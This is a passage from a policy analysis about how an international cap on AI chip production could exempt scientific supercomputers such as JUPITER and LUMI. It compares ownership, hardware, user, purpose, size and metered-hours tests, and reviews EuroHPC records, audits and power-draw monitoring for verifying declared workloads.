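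Government-run computers would be harder to oversee than private ones, because the state would be both the operator and the authority responsible for compliance. A private cloud company's regulator has no stake in its profits, but a state might want the forbidden model itself, so other countries would have good reason to distrust its records. The MIRI draft allows more limited physical access at sites sensitive for national security, and a government could claim that status for a research centre that also does defence work.

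EuroHPC is less vulnerable to this than a national laboratory because no single government controls it and its users come from many countries. A secret training run on the whole of JUPITER would push out hundreds of projects, whose scientists would ask why they had lost their computing time. Such a run would be easier to hide in the host state's share of the time, or to carry out openly as a European research project.

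Even so, the ease of inspecting research machines is a better reason to inspect them than to exempt them. Scher and colleagues compare their scheme to nuclear safeguards, under which countries without nuclear weapons may keep nuclear material if the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that they use it peacefully. A scientific quota could similarly give centres their chips in return for accepting cameras, audits and occasional reruns of their computations.

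### The incentive to relabel

An exemption for scientific computers would change how governments describe their machines. European officials now write openly about commercial use because they have nothing to gain from hiding it. If chips for science were exempt, they would have a reason to emphasise protein research and say less about chatbots. Today's documents are good evidence of how Europe uses its computers, but they can't reliably show how honestly governments would label them under a cap.

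Exempting scientific computers from a cap could save their buyers a lot of money. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. If a cap doubled that price for commercial buyers while exempt buyers still paid the old one, a site the size of JUPITER, with 24,000 chips, would save about $750 million by counting as scientific. That is more than the €510 million that the first eight EuroHPC supercomputers cost to buy. Under a strict cap, scientific status might be worth even more, because a commercial buyer might not get the chips at any price.

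Crude fraud is probably the smaller danger, since a data centre full of paying customers is hard to pass off as a university. A government could get much the same result with steps that each look reasonable:

- It could buy a machine for research and open it to companies later, as happened with LUMI and Leonardo.
- It could build a mixed site and base the label on its scientific users, even if they had less than a tenth of the computing time.
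- It could let a research centre replace its accelerators every year or two and sell the old ones to companies.

The MIRI draft would make the last of these difficult, because the coalition would have to approve every transfer of AI chips and supervise their destruction. The first two need no transfer, because the chips stay in the same building with the same owner and only the users change.

Even an exemption that everyone used honestly would free some chips for commercial use. Suppose a university rents 2,000 accelerators from a cloud company for its simulations, then moves the work to a new exempt supercomputer. The cloud company can then rent those accelerators to an AI developer. Because the supercomputer's chips fall outside the cap, they add to the total supply. A quota would avoid that increase by counting them toward the cap.

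The United States shows how large the relabelling problem could become. In October 2025 its Department of Energy announced several machines to be built with chip and cloud companies. One is Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, in which Nvidia and Oracle are partners. For two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, AMD and its partners were to supply the hardware and capital, and the department was to host the machines and share the computing power with them. These two are research computers at a national laboratory, but their financing and use are partly commercial. If Solstice's chips match Nvidia's B200, which counts as 3.2 H100s in the gigafactory tender, the machine will have about 320,000 H100-equivalents, some 13 times as many as JUPITER. If European negotiators secured a broad exemption to protect JUPITER, it would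 also exempt far more computing power in the United States.

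## Where a scientific exemption could draw the line

A production cap counts chips, so an exemption for science needs a rule for deciding which chips, or what fraction of them, to leave out. The rule could depend on who owns the machine, what chips it has, who uses it, what the work is for, how large the machine or training run is, or how many hours go to each use. These rules give very different results for the same European machines, as four cases show:

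- Climate scientists run a simulation on JUPITER.
- A university trains a language model on JUPITER with 360,000 GPU-hours and releases it openly.
- A start-up trains a model for sale on JUPITER with 600,000 free GPU-hours.
- A cloud company rents 20,000 H100-equivalents in a gigafactory, half the minimum first-phase capacity of a large site, and sells time on them to its own customers.

At 40% utilisation, the university's model would take about 5.2 × 10^23 operations and the start-up's about 8.6 × 10^23. Both runs would be larger than Tilde's but far below the AI Act threshold.

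### Who owns the machine

> An accelerator is exempt while public bodies or non-profit research institutions own more than half of the computer that contains it.

This rule is the easiest to check. An inspector needs the purchase contract and a list of serial numbers, and can make occasional visits to confirm that the chips are still there. All of JUPITER would be exempt because EuroHPC JU owns it. The cloud company's block would count because a private consortium owns the gigafactory's chips.

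The rule covers large private sites but exempts all commercial use of public ones. HammerHAI's new machine would be exempt, although EuroHPC JU describes it as suitable for applications that commercial AI clouds typically handle. A climate group that rented accelerators from a cloud company would not be exempt.

Ownership can also change. The Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation allows EuroHPC JU to sell a high-end supercomputer to another organisation five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. The sale would end the exemption, but the extra chips would already exist. A government could keep the exemption by having a public company buy the chips and lease the whole machine to a private operator.

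### What chips it has

> A chip counts toward the cap if it can perform more than 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second and each of LUMI's AMD accelerators 383 trillion, so both would count. Ordinary processors are usually far below the limit. An inspector would need only the manufacturer's specifications and a few chips to test. A chip factory could apply the rule before shipping a chip, so this rule is the best fit for a production cap.

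It is also the harshest rule for science, because JUPITER's chips would count even if they ran only climate models. A narrower version would count only chips more than ten times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. JUPITER's are about 20 times as fast, so they would still count. LUMI's are only about four times as fast when they use their matrix units at both precisions, so they would be exempt, even though companies trained Poro 34B and Tilde's model on them.

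Chipmakers can also design around a limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with links between chips slowed to just under the threshold. A buyer could also get around a limit by combining very large numbers of slower chips. LineShine, for example, is fast even without accelerators.

### Who the user is

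> Each accelerator-hour that a company uses counts toward the cap.

The number of accelerators to count is a company's GPU-hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so the start-up's 600,000 GPU-hours would count as 68 accelerators. The climate simulation and the university's model would be exempt, and the cloud company's whole block would count.

The inspector would need applications, user accounts and company registers, for the host states' time as well as the Union share.

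The weakness is that one can tell little about a model from the user's legal form. EuroLingua GPT's 8.8 million GPU-hours would be exempt because researchers led the project, while a small firm's simulation of the airflow around a wing would count toward the cap. Mixed teams are harder to classify, since someone would have to divide the hours of a project like OpenEuroLLM between its universities and an AMD subsidiary.

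A company could evade the rule by letting a university apply for the computing time and then taking over the unpublished model. Gigafactories would offer another route, because the preliminary contract terms presented in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) allow public bodies to resell the time they buy. A purchase by a public body would therefore not prove that the user was public.

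### What the work is for

> Each accelerator-hour spent training, fine-tuning or running an AI model counts toward the cap.

Only the climate simulation is clearly exempt under this rule. The university's model counts just as the start-up's does, and the cloud company's block also counts if its customers use it for AI.

An inspector would have to find out what each program does, and could check both the application for computing time and the activity of the chips. Nvidia's monitoring software can report how busy a chip's 64-bit units and tensor cores are, and weeks of steady low-precision work would suggest a neural network. But some climate models now use trained networks in place of their slowest calculations, so the rule would need a threshold, such as half the computing time going to neural networks. A developer could then try to hide AI training inside a large simulation project.

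The rule is also so broad that it would treat a biologist's protein model the same way as a chatbot. Limiting it to general-purpose models would exclude the protein model, but it would also give developers a reason to describe their models as specialised.

An exemption could also define scientific purpose by openness. NAISS (2026), Sweden's national organisation for academic supercomputing, expects users to publish their results unless a contract for industrial or other commercial use provides otherwise. If published work were exempt, the university's model would qualify, as would Tilde's, which the company released, but the start-up's would not. Publication is easy to check, and openness is a sensible criterion for protecting shared knowledge. It is a poor criterion for slowing dangerous AI, because an open model can be as capable as a closed one and is harder to withdraw.

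Export control rules contain definitions of research that a scientific exemption could borrow. American rules leave out "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share without accepting restrictions. The EU's dual-use rules, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, leave out "basic scientific research" that is not mainly directed at a specific practical aim. Training a language model to be useful might not meet the European definition, even at a university. Both exclusions cover knowledge rather than equipment, so they are not precedents for exempting chips, and a laboratory may still need a licence to import a controlled computer.

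### How large the machine or the run is

A size limit could apply to the computer:

> An accelerator is exempt if its computer has no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Or it could apply to the model:

> A computer is exempt if nobody uses it to train a model beyond 10^24 operations, including earlier training elsewhere.

The limit on the computer would exempt most university clusters but count all of JUPITER and the cloud company's block. An inspector could check it with an inventory and an electricity meter. The obvious way to evade it is to build 24 separate computers of 1,000 H100-equivalents each in one hall and connect them later, so the rule would have to treat linked machines as one.

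This approach has a precedent in export control. The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework, published in January 2025, would have let buyers in most countries order up to about 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence, and these orders would not have counted against national quotas. The US government expected many of them to come from universities, hospitals and research organisations, so it used order size as a proxy for harmless use. In May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework, so there is no record of how well the exemption works.

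The limit on the model would exempt all of the first three cases, because the climate scientists train nothing and the university and the start-up both stay below 10^24 operations. The cloud company's block could reach that total in about a day and a half, so it would be exempt only if every customer stayed below the limit. The rule would also fail to cover a customer who used all 20,000 H100-equivalents to run a finished chatbot.

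Enforcing it would require a running total of the computation used to train each model, across all machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help regulate AI, suggests reducing the work by ignoring the vast majority of jobs and looking closely only at very large ones. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so even at 100% utilisation it would take 139,000 GPU-hours to reach 10^24 operations. Inspectors could skip any H100 project smaller than that, including every Playground and Fast Lane grant, provided they could tell when several grants were for the same model.

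### How many hours go to each use

> Every accelerator-hour counts toward the cap unless the operator's records show that it went to a simulation or to research with published results.

This rule combines purpose with openness and puts the burden of proof on the operator. The climate simulation and the university's model would be exempt, and the start-up's hours would count. The cloud company's block would count in full unless the company showed inspectors what its customers had computed.

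It would catch a gradual shift from science to commerce, which a check at purchase would not. But it would miss a project that its users described falsely, and a dishonest operator could alter the logs.

### The four cases and one set of accounts

| Test | Climate simulation | University's open model | Start-up's product model | Cloud company's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
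| Hardware | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| User | Exempt | Exempt | Counts | Counts |
| AI purpose | Exempt | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Size of machine | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Size of training run | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on its customers |
| Metered hours | Exempt | Exempt | Counts | Counts |

The tests nearly agree on the cloud company and differ most on the university and the start-up.

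The choice also changes the totals. In an invented example, a machine of 24,000 H100-equivalents is always busy, with 60% of its hours going to simulation and 40% to AI. Companies use 15% of the machine's hours, all for AI, and the other AI users publish their results. The operator has lost the records for 5% of the machine's hours, all of which went to simulation.

| Test | Share that counts | H100-equivalents counted |
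|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0% | 0 |
| User | 15% | 3,600 |
| Metered hours | 20% | 4,800 |
| AI purpose | 40% | 9,600 |
| Hardware | 100% | 24,000 |

With twenty such machines, the total would range from zero to 480,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the test used. If governments agreed to "exempt science" without choosing a test, they would leave that total undecided.

Companies could train large models even with a small share of the hours. With 15%, they could use 3,600 H100-equivalents all year or the whole machine for 55 days. Either way, they could perform about 4.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, more than four times the AI Act threshold. To prevent this, a government would also need a limit on training runs.

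Idle time complicates the count. The draft hosting contract for mid-range machines sets a usage target of more than 75%, excluding maintenance. If a quarter of the hours were idle, the metered rule would add 6,000 H100-equivalents to the count. That seems harsh on a centre with ordinary gaps between jobs, but it would discourage governments from stockpiling exempt chips. If the rule instead measured AI as a share of the hours used, the owner could lower that share by running pointless simulations.

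### What EuroHPC records could support

The user, purpose, run-size and metered tests all depend on records of use. EuroHPC centres already keep many of these records, but they do so to manage shared machines rather than to enforce a cap. The 2022 draft contract is the best guide to what the centres must report, though the separate contracts for AI-optimised machines may set different requirements.

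Job logs are the strongest part. Under the draft, EuroHPC JU receives monthly data on the number of jobs per queue and per lead investigator, average job size, "workload characteristics" and commercial use. An inspector could use this data to see whether a few projects dominated the machine.

The summaries could still hide a very large run. If 1,000 jobs used four accelerators each and one job used 4,000, the average would be about eight. The draft also measures job size in processor cores, which is a poor measure of AI computing. Inspectors would therefore need the scheduler's original log, with the number and type of accelerators for every job. The listed indicators also omit the precision of the arithmetic, the total number of operations and the model.

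Project declarations could supply some of this. An access call from EuroHPC JU (2024) required users to submit a final report within three months of the end of their allocation, with their results and comments on the resources. For a year-long project, the report might arrive 15 months after training began, which is soon enough for yearly accounts but too late to stop a run.

The declarations would be much more useful if users also stated on the form the model's name, its number of parameters, the amount of training data, the numerical precision and any earlier model they started from. An inspector could then compare the answers with the job log. Suppose the start-up declared a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Training it should take 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^22 operations, but 600,000 H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation would provide ten times as many. The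 company might have run many experiments, written very inefficient software or trained a different model. The mismatch would not prove cheating, but the inspector would know to examine that project more closely.

The AI Act could provide a second source. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing they used for training, though it exempts most open models below the systemic-risk threshold. The start-up would probably have this documentation, but the university might not.

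Limits per run are easy to set, since a scheduler can stop a job that uses too many nodes or a project that has used up its allotted hours. To apply a limit to a model trained under several grants, the centres would need a shared register of models and their saved states.

Auditing the hours sold would be the most familiar check, because invoices provide a second record. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, each million hours sold should produce €2 million in fees, and an auditor could ask about any difference. But the start-up paid nothing, so it would leave no invoice. The preliminary terms for gigafactories let operators claim payment every quarter for services delivered, which should produce good records of the public purchases but not of the cloud company's sales.

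EuroHPC JU's audit powers are fairly broad. Under the draft, the host must keep audit records online for at least 90 days, and then offline for the length of the contract or as EuroHPC JU requires. The host must also protect the records so that nobody can later deny having made an entry. EuroHPC JU can send its own staff or authorise an outside body, so it might be able to appoint international inspectors. But it must normally give seven days' notice of a visit, which is long enough to stop a forbidden run and delete the model.

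The current penalties are too small to enforce an exemption from a cap. For serious or persistent breaches of its deadlines, a host pays damages of 20% of the cost of computing for the hours concerned, up to €1 million a year. EuroHPC JU can also recover money it should not have paid. These amounts may get a centre to deliver its reports on time, but they are trivial compared with the $750 million that a site the size of JUPITER might save through an exemption if a cap doubled chip prices.

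### Checking the records against the chips

Inspectors who distrust an operator's logs could measure the current its chips draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software learned only from permitted activity, either idling or running a finished model. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, including training that the experimenter had disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

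These results are strong, but they cover only one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. They also depend on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed training into these recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

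A scientific computer would be harder to monitor than this experiment suggests. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the operator has not declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI computing that was missing from the reference. A centre like JUPITER runs programs for many projects, and users change their code constantly, so recording a reference for every version would be a great deal of work.

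The method might suit commercial inference better. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a large fraction of AI chips to run a fairly small number of popular workloads, which inspectors could match to approved patterns. They are unsure how much one workload's pattern varies, for example when the same model runs on 16 chips instead of 128. If the variation is manageable, the cloud company's block could be easier to check electrically than JUPITER, even though JUPITER has better project records.

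Inspectors could instead use software that has learned from examples to recognise AI training. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, such software identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, though detection fell sharply when training was disguised in certain ways. Earlier researchers recognised programs on supercomputers from their power use, but assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything.

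None of these methods can distinguish the university's training from the start-up's, because the chips do the same arithmetic for both. Measurements could support the purpose test and perhaps the limit on training runs, but the user test would depend on contracts and declarations.

### A limit on making chips and a limit on using them

A production cap applies once, when a chip is manufactured. The chip may then run for five years or more, and its users and their work can change every day. Only the hardware test relies entirely on facts fixed at manufacture.

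Suppose a regulator expected companies to use 15% of the 24,000-chip machine and so counted 3,600 H100-equivalents at purchase. If companies used 15% for three years and 50% for the next two, their average would be 29%, or 6,960 H100-equivalents. The regulator could subtract the uncounted 3,360 from a later year's production, but the companies would already have used the extra computing.

A deposit would reverse the risk. The owner would need allowances under the cap for all 24,000 H100-equivalents at the start and would get some back after each year of audited scientific use. If 85% of use were scientific over five years, the owner would recover 4,080 allowances a year. This would give the centre a strong reason to keep complete records. But few universities could afford the initial cost unless a public fund lent them the allowances.

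Contracts can also attach conditions to chips after their sale. According to EuroHPC JU, the preliminary gigafactory terms would allow a consortium to use its processors only for the gigafactory and would forbid transfers without EuroHPC JU's consent. Operators with American chips would also have to comply with any US restrictions on how the chips are used. Similar terms could stop a research centre from selling exempt accelerators to a company, but the centre could still sell the company time on them unless the contract also limited the hours.

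A regulator could enforce such a limit by ordering the centre to reduce commercial use, or by refusing it exempt chips for its next machine. Refusal would be a serious penalty for a centre that replaces its supercomputer every five or six years, but a weak one in the first year after a new machine arrives. For most of a machine's life, the regulator would need the power to restrict how it is used directly.
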